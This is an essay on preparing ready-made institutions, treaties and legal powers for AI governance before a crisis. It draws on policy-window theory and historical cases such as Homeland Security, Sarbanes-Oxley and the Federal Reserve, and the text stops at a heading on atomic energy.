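# Preparing institutional options for AI governance before a crisis

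## What it means to prepare institutions before a crisis

Preparing institutional options for AI governance means designing bodies, agreements and legal powers for artificial intelligence before governments have the will to adopt them. After a serious accident or attack, a government may have only a few weeks in which the legislature, ministries and public will accept something new. Nobody can design an international inspectorate or draft a sound licensing law in that time, so ministers adopt proposals that already exist. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the Substack writer gabsherm gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, the American anti-terrorism statute of 2001. Its core was a set of surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support, and Congress passed it within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write in *Breaking the deadlock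 on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that if the world waits for a crisis without preparing, a system of AI governance will emerge anyway, and it may be a bad one.

The technology at issue is mostly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these systems. Some openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* singles out the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England as the one that took this aim seriously. That year Britain announced a government AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks, and committed £100 million to it over two years. Other countries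 founded their own institutes, and the institutes formed an international network. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and more than 100 experts write the *International AI Safety Report*. None of these bodies can order a company to stop building or releasing a model.

### Prepared options, menus and readiness

A prepared option is a design for an institution, agreement or legal power, worked out before there is political will to adopt it. Other fields have many of them. Chatham House points to the draft treaties and amendments on arms control, climate, finance and trade that sit in government offices around the world. One of them, an American-led text on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (refrigerant gases that warm the climate), was complete years before states agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

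A menu is a set of prepared options that differ in function, membership or strength. An institution's function is the job it does, such as assessing risk, setting standards or verifying that parties keep an agreement. The argument for preparing a menu rather than a single design is that nobody knows which crisis will come. An inspection treaty between rival powers would be little help to a government whose payment systems have just stopped because one AI supplier failed, nor would a national power to shut down data centres help much against a model that runs abroad. A menu also gives negotiators alternatives when their first choice fails. If a rival state refuses inspectors, a weaker agreement to report accidents may still be possible, provided that somebody has drafted it.

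Readiness is how far someone has taken an option, and it is useful to distinguish four levels.

The first level of preparation is a bare idea that fits in a sentence. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments give AI safety institutes a formal mandate to respond in a crisis. That recommendation remains at the first level until somebody decides what an institute may order, whom it may order, and who can overrule it.

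A list of functions describes what the institution would do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of models developed with computing power above a set threshold. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance practices. A network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is enough detail for a minister to understand what she would be agreeing to, but turning it into law would require settling much else, such as how the institutes vote and what happens when a state rejects their decision.

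A draft text has clauses that a legislature or a conference can amend and vote on. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, failed in 2024, but any legislature can still start from its wording. For international drafts, Chatham House sets the condition that drafters settle the core architecture (scope and function) beforehand.

At the fourth level, a body or power exists and only needs activating. It may be a working organisation with staff and money, or a dormant power, meaning a legal authority that a legislature has enacted but that stays unused until an agreed condition occurs. Britain's AI Security Institute is the nearest AI example. It has a budget and experience of testing models, but it falls short because its job is to test and advise. A government would have to give it legal power before it could issue orders in an emergency.

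A bad bill can be as ready as a good one, and officials in a hurry may well choose it over a better idea that exists only as a paragraph.

### Kingdon's three streams

Most writing on this subject takes its account of political timing from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* examined US federal politics. Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to notice particular issues, helped by bad statistics, complaints about existing programmes, or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government write proposals and criticise each other's. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, shifts in the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is the short period in which the three streams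 can join, so that officials care about a problem, have a workable solution available and have a motive to choose it. If any of these is missing, the window closes and little changes.

*Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) sums up Kingdon's finding that solutions are developed first and then attached to problems, rather than commissioned after officials identify a problem. This is because attention jumps quickly from one issue to the next, whereas a proposal for major change can need years or even decades before enough people in the field accept it. They have to read it, object to it, see it revised and get used to it, a process Kingdon called softening up. By the time a window opens, he wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

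Someone also has to connect an existing solution to the current problem. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs and compared those in American federal politics to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney's survey of later studies suggests that policy entrepreneurs have more control in smaller settings, such as a city government or a regional health service, where one person can be active in all three streams.

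Forty years of research have complicated this account in ways that matter to anyone with a draft AI treaty. A proposal can reach the agenda and still not be adopted. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, describes a model with two windows. A problem and a solution meet in the agenda window and produce a proposal, and party numbers and vetoes determine whether it passes in the decision window. Windows also need not come from shocks. Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canadian politics in which elections, which can be planned for, were the most frequent source.

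Cairney, drawing on Peter Hall's work on Britain, points out that softening up may stop mattering in a crisis deep enough to discredit the prevailing way of thinking, because the old ideas and the people who held them lose their standing. A proposal whose supporters spent ten years winning over the established experts could then be the wrong one to have. It is hard to know how often this happens. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that apply Kingdon's framework, and they report a persistent complaint that scholars use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. The framework is therefore a decent guide to what to prepare, but probably a poor way to predict when it will be needed.

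### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland gave it a precise definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get or whether anything will follow. He built the theory on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the four subjects of *After Disaster*.

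Many disasters do not change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill did, ending a long deadlock in Congress and leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings regularly dominate the American agenda but seldom change the law, because each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which opportunities for policy change tended to open as experience of the same problem accumulated over several events, rather than after a single event. Even when a disaster does lead to a new law, the law may change little, since many such laws simply send more money to existing programmes.

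Some AI harms fit Birkland's definition well. In late December 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images, some of them of minors. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) puts the rate at thousands an hour. The harm was sudden and publicly visible, and it hurt identifiable people. Other AI harms fit badly because officials and the public may not learn of them right away. When a model fails inside a company, the developer may know weeks before any official does, and Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies hold most of the relevant data on AI failures. A slow harm, such as a gradual loss of entry-level jobs, has no moment of discovery. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19, though it dominated Congress and the news, was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected it, it was not confined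 to one place, and it unfolded over months. By early 2021 they saw little sign of the lesson-learning that sudden disasters sometimes produce. Someone preparing for a slow AI crisis should perhaps not count on the crisis itself to open a window for policy change.

### Who wins when the window opens

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He saw it as his job to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them alive until the politically impossible became inevitable.

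People who quote Friedman's line about ideas "lying around" tend to leave out the more modest claims around it. Friedman denied that his book, or any book, had changed public opinion. He credited experience of inflation, high taxes, the Vietnam War and the disappointments of socialism abroad. His book listed fourteen government activities that he thought unjustified. Twenty years later, the United States had ended one of them, the peacetime draft, and had moved further from his position on several others. Keeping an idea available takes little effort, but by Friedman's own count it rarely leads to adoption.

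Friedman also differs from Kingdon and Birkland on who benefits from a window. If Friedman is right, the advantage goes to whoever has kept an alternative available, even one that respectable opinion rejects. For Kingdon, the winning proposal must also have been through years of criticism, seem workable to officials, be tolerable to enough of the people concerned, and have a persistent sponsor with access. Birkland emphasises organisation. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that after an event some groups work to expand the issue and others to contain it, so the beneficiaries may be people who want no new institution.

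For AI, the organised party is industry. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States. Signé reports research that describes the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", active in all three of Kingdon's streams at once because they influence which problems get noticed, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. Outsiders have a further disadvantage, since gabsherm notes that his main examples of ready-made crisis legislation (the PATRIOT Act, the 2008 bank rescue and a 2022 cyber-incident reporting law) all came out of relationships inside government. These three cases, all American, suggest that a design has better prospects in a ministry's own files than on a think tank's website.

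### Emergency response and campaigning

Two other activities go on alongside the preparation of institutions, and writers often run them together with it.

Operational emergency response deals with the incident itself, including who is on call, who can have a model switched off, how governments warn each other and what officials tell the public. It produces contact lists, protocols and exercises, and it succeeds if the damage stays small. Institutional preparation is for the weeks and months afterwards, when governments decide what permanent arrangements to make. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend both emergency response measures, such as shutdown protocols and diplomatic back-channels, and institutional preparation, such as off-the-shelf treaties. The two overlap when the planned institution is itself an emergency body, because someone must both write its mandate and rehearse its work.

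Campaigning means trying to get one policy adopted, now or at the next opportunity. gabsherm acknowledges that his project is of this kind, a communication strategy for advocates, and distinguishes it from crisis preparedness. He advises advocates to cultivate legislative staff, circulate proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, and define the problem before industry does. Someone who prepares a menu of options, by contrast, succeeds if decision-makers find one that fits the crisis they face, even if she would not have picked it herself. This makes the work useful to people with opposed aims. Chatham House notes that some advocates of AI governance want to prevent a catastrophe, while others want to protect national industries or even speed up AI development.

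The distinction is not clean, though, and Kingdon's account explains why. A design kept private to look neutral misses what he calls "softening up" and may fail when it first reaches people who could have fixed it, but circulating a design widely attracts opponents. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes the second problem in the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when safety organisations pushed for binding rules on dangers that had mostly not yet appeared. In Leicht's view, they lost credibility by giving warnings that seemed premature, and the fight over SB 1047 left behind opponents who know one another and have their arguments ready.

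### Waiting for a shock or building now

Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding international rules will probably have to wait for a shock. They argued in March 2026 that the United States has no incentive to use a treaty to bind an industry it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes. In their view, only a crisis would make inaction worse than agreement.

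Others see no reason to wait. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, believes an agreement is already in every country's rational interest, as it was with nuclear risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty for adoption now, with measures that states could apply immediately and a structure they could adjust as research advances. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) questions whether there is a deadlock at all. He sees a distributed system of governance already emerging in forums that cooperate on shared problems without requiring uniform rules.

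Leicht's position lies between these. He would build institutions early but leave most binding rules until the risks are tangible, because a new safety institute provokes far less resistance than a new obligation on companies, and its advice will carry weight at the next opportunity to pass rules. He grants that the argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without medium-sized accidents first to serve as warnings. Another weakness, shown by events since he wrote, is that governments can also weaken or close these institutions in quiet periods. According to gabsherm, a restructuring narrowed the American institute's mission. Other federal advisory bodies have gone dormant or been abolished in the middle of an investigation.

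## Whether institutions built in a crisis turn out badly

Much of the case for preparing rests on the claim that bodies and laws made in the weeks after a shock are worse than the ones governments would have made with more time. If the claim is wrong, an AI agency improvised after an accident would do about as well as one that experts had spent five years designing. Wilkinson and colleagues hold a mild version of the claim. They think that whether governance after a crisis is effective, fair or durable depends heavily on earlier preparation.

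People who expect institutions built in a crisis to turn out badly usually give the following reasons. Legislators have too little time to learn what went wrong, so they may legislate against the wrong thing. Only a few people see the draft, and those who would have spotted its faults are often left out. When there is an election or a market crash, voters reward politicians for passing something, and few ask what it contains. Review is weak because committees skip hearings or hold them before any text exists. Once the law is in force, agencies hire staff, companies adapt and legislators acquire a stake in the new arrangement, so its errors can last for decades.

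Two American measures of 2002 are well-known examples, and neither supports the claim as neatly as its reputation suggests.

### The Department of Homeland Security

President George W. Bush did not at first want a homeland security department. On 8 October 2001, four weeks after the September 11 attacks, he set up an Office of Homeland Security inside the White House by executive order (Congressional Research Service, 2004) and put Tom Ridge in charge. Critics in Congress wanted a body that answered to them, but the White House resisted for months. Its budget director, Mitch Daniels, argued that if Ridge had to answer to Congress, the war on terrorism would be run "by a committee of 535 people" (quoted by the Wilson Center).

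In June 2002 Bush changed his mind and announced his support for a homeland security department. A federal commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had already recommended a homeland security agency in early 2001, built around the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The White House drew up its own plan, which was far larger than any other proposal. Congress created the department in November 2002, fourteen months after the September 11 attacks but only about five months after Bush's announcement. It absorbed 22 agencies, including an animal disease laboratory on Plum Island. *Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) puts the staff at nearly a quarter of a million, although counts at the time of the merger were nearer 170,000.

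Some of what happened fits the haste explanation. A witness from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had rushed out its plan before the congressional intelligence panels had established what went wrong before September 11. The early signs pointed to poor coordination within and between the intelligence agencies, but the plan left out the CIA and the FBI and rearranged other agencies. Cato would probably have opposed any large new department, but its point that the plan didn't match the problem is hard to rebut.

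The department's most visible failure came in 2005, when FEMA, by then part of an organisation preoccupied with terrorism, responded slowly after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow, 2006) describes the department as understaffed, underfunded and dysfunctional, with new duties displacing old ones. The Mercatus Center points to additional layers of bureaucracy above FEMA and overlapping oversight. Two decades later, Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary of the department, called it "an agency no one wanted and everyone is stuck with" in a feature that the Government Accountability Project republished.

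Haste does not explain other failures well. In a separate paper on the Coast Guard, Cuéllar describes how new missions and budget pressure constrained its environmental and safety regulation after it joined the Department of Homeland Security. A bipartisan group of legislators had predicted this and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department, but they lost the vote. More time would not have revealed the problem, since these legislators already knew about it.

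Cohen and colleagues suggest why the White House might have accepted such damage. They think Bush reversed himself partly to avoid losing a major legislative fight, but they give more weight to the merger's potential to weaken domestic regulation. Bush promised that the department would need no additional money, so an agency that took on security duties had to pay for them by cutting its older work. The White House pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its aides had identified security risks in the merger. It was willing to consider including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which Cohen and colleagues find hard to explain if security was the only aim.

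This argument is about motives, and the paper concedes that it cannot establish how far Bush and his advisers planned the effect. But it also concludes that the merger harmed functions plainly relevant to security, and its explanation does not depend on a shortage of time. The crisis mattered because it weakened the organised interests that normally block a reorganisation, which left the president freer to pursue his own purposes. A slower timetable would not have changed those purposes.

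### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on auditing and corporate governance after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, two of America's largest companies. The House of Representatives passed a bill on 24 April 2002 by 334 votes to 90, after one day of debate. The Senate debated a tougher bill for a week in July, around the time of WorldCom's collapse. By then the S&P 500 share index had fallen by more than a third in a year, and midterm elections were four months away. President George W. Bush signed the act on 30 July.

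*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano, makes the best-known case against the Act. It examines four of the Act's requirements. Every listed company had to have an audit committee of only independent directors. Auditors could no longer sell most consulting services to the companies they audited. Companies could not lend money to their executives. Chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify the accounts personally.

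Romano then reviewed finance and accounting research on each requirement. She collected 16 studies of audit committees, and ten found that complete independence did not improve performance, whether measured by financial results or by the absence of accounting irregularities. Five did find an improvement, but she rejected three of those as methodologically flawed. She also collected 25 studies of consulting by auditors. Nineteen suggested that the ban addressed a problem that did not exist. Most of those nineteen found no connection between consulting fees and audit quality, and three found that consulting improved audits. She acknowledged that regressions of this kind cannot establish causes, because well-run companies may choose different directors.

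Her further charge, that Congress ignored this literature, is weaker than the study counts suggest, because 13 of the 25 studies on consulting are dated 2003 or later, after the act had passed, though drafts of some may have circulated earlier. Better evidence for her charge is a review published in 2000 by an expert panel that the accounting profession had set up at the regulator's request. The panel examined 126 audits. In 37 of them the auditor had also sold the client services other than tax work, and the panel found no case in which this had harmed the audit.

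The Senate's procedure had the faults we would expect if the haste explanation were right. Its banking committee held ten hearings without a bill to consider and called no witnesses from the business community. A former chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave senators articles he had written that cast doubt on independent audit committees, but none of the senators asked him about those doubts. The ban on executive loans began as one witness's suggestion that companies disclose such loans and put the larger ones to a shareholder vote. The committee's chairman asked six other witnesses about it, and only one wanted a ban. The committee therefore wrote a disclosure rule, but the Senate replaced it with a ban through a floor amendment, without debate.

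### Old proposals and untested proposals

Of the four requirements, only the loan ban had played no part in recent policy debate. Romano describes many of the act's governance provisions as "recycled ideas". Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Clinton, had campaigned for years to stop auditors from selling consulting services. In November 2000, with his term about to end and both parties in Congress on the accountants' side, he settled for a partial ban. Enron's collapse a year later revived the proposal. Levitt and his former chief accountant advised the Democrats who wrote the bill, and Romano writes that Levitt had "ready-made solutions" to offer.

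Levitt did everything that Kingdon's theory recommends, but if Romano reads the evidence correctly, the result was still a bad rule. This counts against any simple case for preparation, because the old proposals did no better on her test than the one that senators improvised. The consulting ban had become familiar over the years, and legislators who recognised it may have mistaken familiarity for proof that it would work. A plan to license AI developers could become familiar in the same way without being tested. It will be no better after six years of waiting unless somebody checks whether licensing would have prevented the accidents that happened in that time.

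Romano's own history also suggests that time is not the main issue. Congress passed the federal securities laws of the 1930s after several years of Senate hearings and a change of administration, and she thinks they were not worth their cost either. She blames hearings that a committee's counsel had staged to support a conclusion he already held. She would prefer to leave corporate governance to the states, which compete for companies' registrations. A reader less confident in that competition will find fewer mistakes in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than she does. *Criticizing the Critics* (Brown 2006) made this reply. Brown conceded that Congress had not vetted the act in the traditional way, but attributed the ferocity of the attacks to academics whose theory of corporate law it contradicted, and thought that governance had improved.

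### What later research found

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers in accounting, finance and law on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Surveys of informed people suggested that financial reporting had improved. The direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on small companies, but they declined over time as regulators changed how they applied the act. The research did not allow a reliable causal estimate of the act's net effect, so the review did not declare it a success.

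The dispute over costs is mostly about Section 404, which requires managers to assess their company's internal financial controls and an outside auditor to vouch for them. In a 2004 survey that Romano cites, companies with revenue above $5 billion expected to spend $2.9 million each on outside help, software and extra audit fees, while those with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200. The small companies expected to spend roughly fifteen times as much per dollar of revenue, although only ten of them answered. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found the same pattern in a 2025 report, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, and noted research suggesting that later exemptions had given smaller companies some relief.

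Researchers still disagree about how heavy a burden section 404 is. Fischer, Gral and Lehner, in *SOX section 404 twenty years after*, report that most authors think the section's compliance costs far outweigh its benefits, though they expect benefits in the long run. Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that the auditor's part of the section may reduce innovation at young companies. Dharmapala looked for companies that kept the value of their publicly traded shares just below the level at which heavier rules apply, as many would if the rules were very expensive. The study found no sign of this before the act, a modest amount between 2003 and 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015.

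Coates and Srinivasan also found that the act and the institutions it created had survived almost intact. They may have lasted because they work, or because federal statutes are hard to repeal. Romano had warned about the second possibility, since Congress had written into law requirements that had previously been in stock exchange and SEC rules, which are much easier to revise. Her criticism is mainly about rules, though, and does not cover the act's one new institution, a public board to oversee auditors.

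### Bodies built fast that lasted

Some international bodies that governments set up quickly are still operating. A former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, gives two examples in a 2026 article for IPS Journal. Governments set up the International Energy Agency in November 1974, about a year after Arab producers cut off oil exports to the United States and some of its allies. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, dates from 1989. According to the article, governments in such moments decided what the new body had to do and then gave it the means, without waiting for a perfect institutional fit.

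The article is an argument for an international AI agency and contains no test of how well either body performed. The energy agency's record is mixed. It has coordinated releases of emergency oil stocks several times, but during the 1979 oil shock its members never activated the oil-sharing system for which they had founded it. The task force is a doubtful example because no single disaster preceded it. G7 leaders created it at a summit in response to a long-running problem with drug money. It is evidence that governments can act fast, but not that they act well in a crisis. The survival of both bodies is weak evidence of success, since the Department of Homeland Security has also lasted more than twenty years.

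Both bodies had narrow jobs and relied on existing resources, including the OECD's offices and staff in Paris. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, is a purer example of this approach. The G20 governments created it in 2009 by expanding the membership and mandate of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had started ten years earlier after the Asian financial crisis. An earlier crisis had therefore produced what looked like advance preparation in 2009.

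### Chatham House's three crises

Chatham House has made the most direct attempt so far to draw lessons for AI from earlier crises, using the Financial Stability Board as an example. Its researchers used published material and expert interviews to compare the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. They chose these crises because they differed in global impact, in how much one country's outcome depended on another's, and in the kind of response, which the researchers label interventionist, networked and improvised.

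They conclude that four things affect whether a crisis leads to effective governance. One is framing, or whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat. Another is whether authority becomes concentrated in people or institutions that others accept as legitimate. Channels for carrying out decisions, such as legal mandates and international forums, also have to be available, because crises speed up their use but rarely create them. Finally, the main participants' incentives have to stay aligned long enough for the reform to last.

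The researchers treat the response to the financial crisis as a success. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the panic was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. New capital rules for banks and new oversight followed. The researchers acknowledge that the success of the response remains disputed and that poorer countries had to accept the new rules despite having little say in them.

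WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's newly established National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the public side of the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Almost nothing changed internationally, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. Luck also helped, because an independent researcher stopped the attack the same evening by buying a domain name.

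The researchers treat COVID-19 as a warning because it produced few lasting international institutions despite its death toll. Official figures put deaths at more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. The researchers blame disputes over the virus's origin, the politicisation of experts, vaccine nationalism and the World Health Organization's (WHO) lack of enforcement powers. They infer that AI governance would have the best prospects after a crisis that harms all the major powers equally, has a clear cause and occurs in a sector where people already trust the experts.

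These inferences are sensible, but three cases cannot establish them. Many other explanations would fit three crises as well as these four factors do, and the researchers chose the cases knowing how each had ended. They also attribute the success of the response to the financial crisis to symmetric harm, existing capacity, a clear understanding of the problem and concentrated authority, a list that only partly overlaps with their original four factors.

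The most important finding for preparation is that crisis governance works best when it can use existing institutions. COVID-19 is a further difficulty for this finding. In 2020 the WHO was over seventy years old and already had an emergency committee and a legal procedure for declaring an international emergency, which it used that January. The researchers reply, in effect, that the WHO was too weak. That is probably true, but an official today cannot tell whether an AI safety institute will prove strong enough. Building a new institution from existing ones doesn't guarantee success either. Congress formed the Department of Homeland Security almost entirely from working agencies, but gave them new duties and no new money. The members of the Financial Stability Forum, by contrast, kept their existing duties and gained a stronger body in which to meet.

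### Design by opponents

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that American agencies perform poorly because people who do not want them to perform well help to design them. Haste plays little part in this explanation. A group that cannot stop a new agency can still bargain over its structure. It asks for divided authority, extra procedural steps, rights of appeal and a hostile supervisor, and the agency's supporters concede these to get the bill passed. The supporters also weaken the agency themselves. They know that they may lose the next election, so they write detailed rules that a later government cannot easily change, and those rules also constrain the agency's own experts.

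Amy Zegart extended the argument to national security in *Flawed by Design* (1999), a study of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council. She found that interest groups and Congress had less influence in this area, and presidents and rival departments had more. The existing military and intelligence services did not want to serve under a strong central agency, and the CIA that emerged in 1947 had little power over them. Its founders had argued about the design for most of two years, so lack of time does not explain its weaknesses.

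Moe and Romano disagree about how opponents affect an institution's design. Romano thinks that Sarbanes-Oxley suffered because Enron's collapse had discredited business and the accounting profession, so nobody with influence was left to point out its faults. On Moe's account, an institution should turn out better when its opponents are weak, so the aftermath of a disaster could be the best time to build one. Both effects seem real. Opponents can improve a rule by explaining that it will not work, or make it worse by trading votes for a crippling appeals procedure, and the same person may do both.

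### What each explanation implies for preparation

If institutions built in a crisis turn out badly because they are rushed, the remedy is to draft the text, hold the hearings, ask hostile experts to attack the draft and check it against past incidents before a crisis begins. Objections from AI companies are also more useful then, because there is no pending vote to bargain over. Romano doubted that Congress could ever show restraint in an emergency, and proposed instead that emergency laws should expire unless legislators renew them.

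If Moe and Zegart are right, even a well-made draft is only a starting point for negotiation. The drafters need to decide which clauses they can give up and which the body cannot do without, such as an inspector's right to examine a model before its release. They should also decide in advance when a weakened version would be worse than nothing, since nobody will want to make that decision on the night of the vote. Circulating a draft early is known to attract opponents, and that drawback is more serious if Moe and Zegart are right.

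Judging by Cohen and colleagues' account of Homeland Security, one danger is that a president may take up a modest proposal and enlarge it for his own reasons. The Hart–Rudman design did nothing to prevent that. A narrow mandate, with funding attached to each new duty, would at least make such a change easier to see.

None of this evidence shows how much harm haste does, because that would require comparing institutions built in a crisis with the same institutions built in calm conditions, and such pairs hardly exist. The legal historian Stuart Banner, whose work Romano cites, found that most major new securities regulation in Britain and the United States followed a stock market crash, so that field has few laws passed in calm conditions to use as a comparison. Without a crisis, the same institution might also never have been built. The consulting ban is a rare case in which both conditions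 are on record. Levitt pursued it in 2000, with time, evidence and industry involvement, and got only a partial ban. That weaker rule was the realistic alternative to the hurried rule of 2002, so the haste did harm only if the weaker rule was better.

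## What earlier ready-made plans did when they were needed

Levitt's proposed ban on consulting by auditors became law in less than two years. Other ready-made plans have taken from a few months to seven years. Governments have nearly always changed the plans before adopting them, and the changes indicate which parts of a design its opponents will accept.

### The Federal Reserve

In October 1907 a run on New York's trust companies turned into a national panic, and banks across the United States stopped exchanging deposits for cash. Part of the trouble was that the law let national banks issue paper money only against federal government bonds, so the supply of notes could not grow when depositors all wanted them at once.

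Congress could not agree on a remedy. Some legislators wanted to let banks issue notes against other assets, and others wanted a central bank. They settled for a stopgap, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Aldrich–Vreeland Act of May 1908 allowed the Treasury, until 30 June 1914, to release up to $500 million in emergency currency during a crisis, secured by various bonds and commercial loans. The Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* calls this a "temporary palliative". The same act set up a National Monetary Commission of nine senators and nine representatives to devise a permanent reform.

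Senator Nelson Aldrich, who chaired the commission, spent two years studying banking systems at home and in Europe. In November 1910 he took five men, three of them New York bankers, to a private club on an island off Georgia. Richardson and Romero write in *The Meeting at Jekyll Island* that the party pretended to be going duck hunting because Aldrich knew that ties to Wall Street could sink his bill. In a little over a week the six men designed a central bank with fifteen branches. It would hold its member banks' reserves, issue currency and buy short-term commercial loans. The banks in each district would elect their branch's directors, with more votes for larger banks.

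Aldrich (1911) presented the design to the commission two months later in *Suggested Plan for Monetary Legislation*. He called it an outline for a tentative plan and did not tell the commission who had helped him write it. The commission reported to Congress in January 1912 and attached a bill. Bankers, chambers of commerce and economists endorsed the plan, according to *Plan Of National Monetary Commission*, a chapter of an old banking textbook. The House committee that received the bill never sent it on for a vote. Democrats objected that the biggest banks could dominate the new institution. They campaigned against the plan in 1912 and won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

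But the Democratic leaders wanted their own banking reform. Carter Glass and Robert Owen, who chaired the two banking committees, wrote new bills and consulted Paul Warburg, one of the bankers from the island. Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913. Richardson and Romero find that its technical details closely resemble those of Aldrich's plan. The Democrats changed who controlled the system by putting regional banks under a board in Washington whose members the president appointed.

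Glass later claimed the main ideas as his own, and Warburg published a line-by-line comparison of the two bills to refute him. Both men had reputations at stake, but critics of the Federal Reserve also see the resemblance, so it is fairly well established. A policy analysis from the Cato Institute finds many of the Aldrich plan's features in the 1913 act and criticizes them. It argues that the commission was a façade for a plan Aldrich had made under the influence of New York bankers, and that a better reform lost out. That reform would have let banks open branches nationwide and issue notes against their general assets, as banks did in Canada, which had no panics.

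Cato's complaint about procedure does not depend on its usual preference for deregulation. The commission published nearly fifty volumes of research but offered Congress only one design. A commission that had prepared several options would have drafted the branch-banking bill as well.

### The emergency currency in 1914

No bank had asked for any of the emergency currency since 1908, perhaps because asking would have publicly revealed that the bank was in trouble. In June 1913 the new Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, publicly offered it to any bank that qualified, and again none applied. Silber (2007), in *The Great Financial Crisis of 1914*, found that railroad shares nevertheless rose by more than 2.5 per cent the next day. He takes this as a sign that investors valued the power to issue the currency even while it was unused, though one day's share prices are weak evidence.

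The power to issue emergency currency under the Aldrich-Vreeland Act was due to lapse on 30 June 1914, but Congress had extended it by a year in the Federal Reserve Act. On 27 July, with Europe about to go to war, foreigners began to turn their dollars into gold. The new Reserve Banks did not open until November, so without the extension the United States would have had neither emergency currency nor a working central bank when the crisis began.

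McAdoo faced two dangers. Europeans might sell their American securities and take the proceeds home in gold, so he asked the New York Stock Exchange to close, and it stayed shut for more than four months. Americans might also rush to withdraw cash, so he invoked the 1908 power on 4 August. *Emergency Measures Of 1914*, another textbook chapter, records that Congress had to amend the law the same day to let more banks use it. The Treasury already had the notes in stock, and nearly $369 million was outstanding on 23 October, according to the encyclopedia entry *Aldrich–Vreeland Act*.

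Banks kept paying out cash throughout the crisis. From August to October 1914 the money supply grew at an annual rate of 9.8 per cent, but in the last three months of 1907 it had shrunk at a rate of 11.6 per cent. Silber calls this contrast suggestive but not conclusive, since McAdoo had also closed the exchange and organised war-risk insurance to get exports moving. He particularly credits the design for letting each bank decide when to apply and for how much once the secretary had declared an emergency. Cash therefore went where depositors were demanding it, and no official had to judge each case.

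This case makes Romano's idea of letting emergency laws expire by default look less attractive. Under the original expiry date, the Treasury would have lost a useful power four weeks before it needed it, and Congress had postponed that date for reasons unrelated to war. The power eventually expired in June 1915. Silber thinks it could have helped in the banking crisis of 1930, when Reserve Banks used their discretion over lending inconsistently.

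### International control of atomic energy

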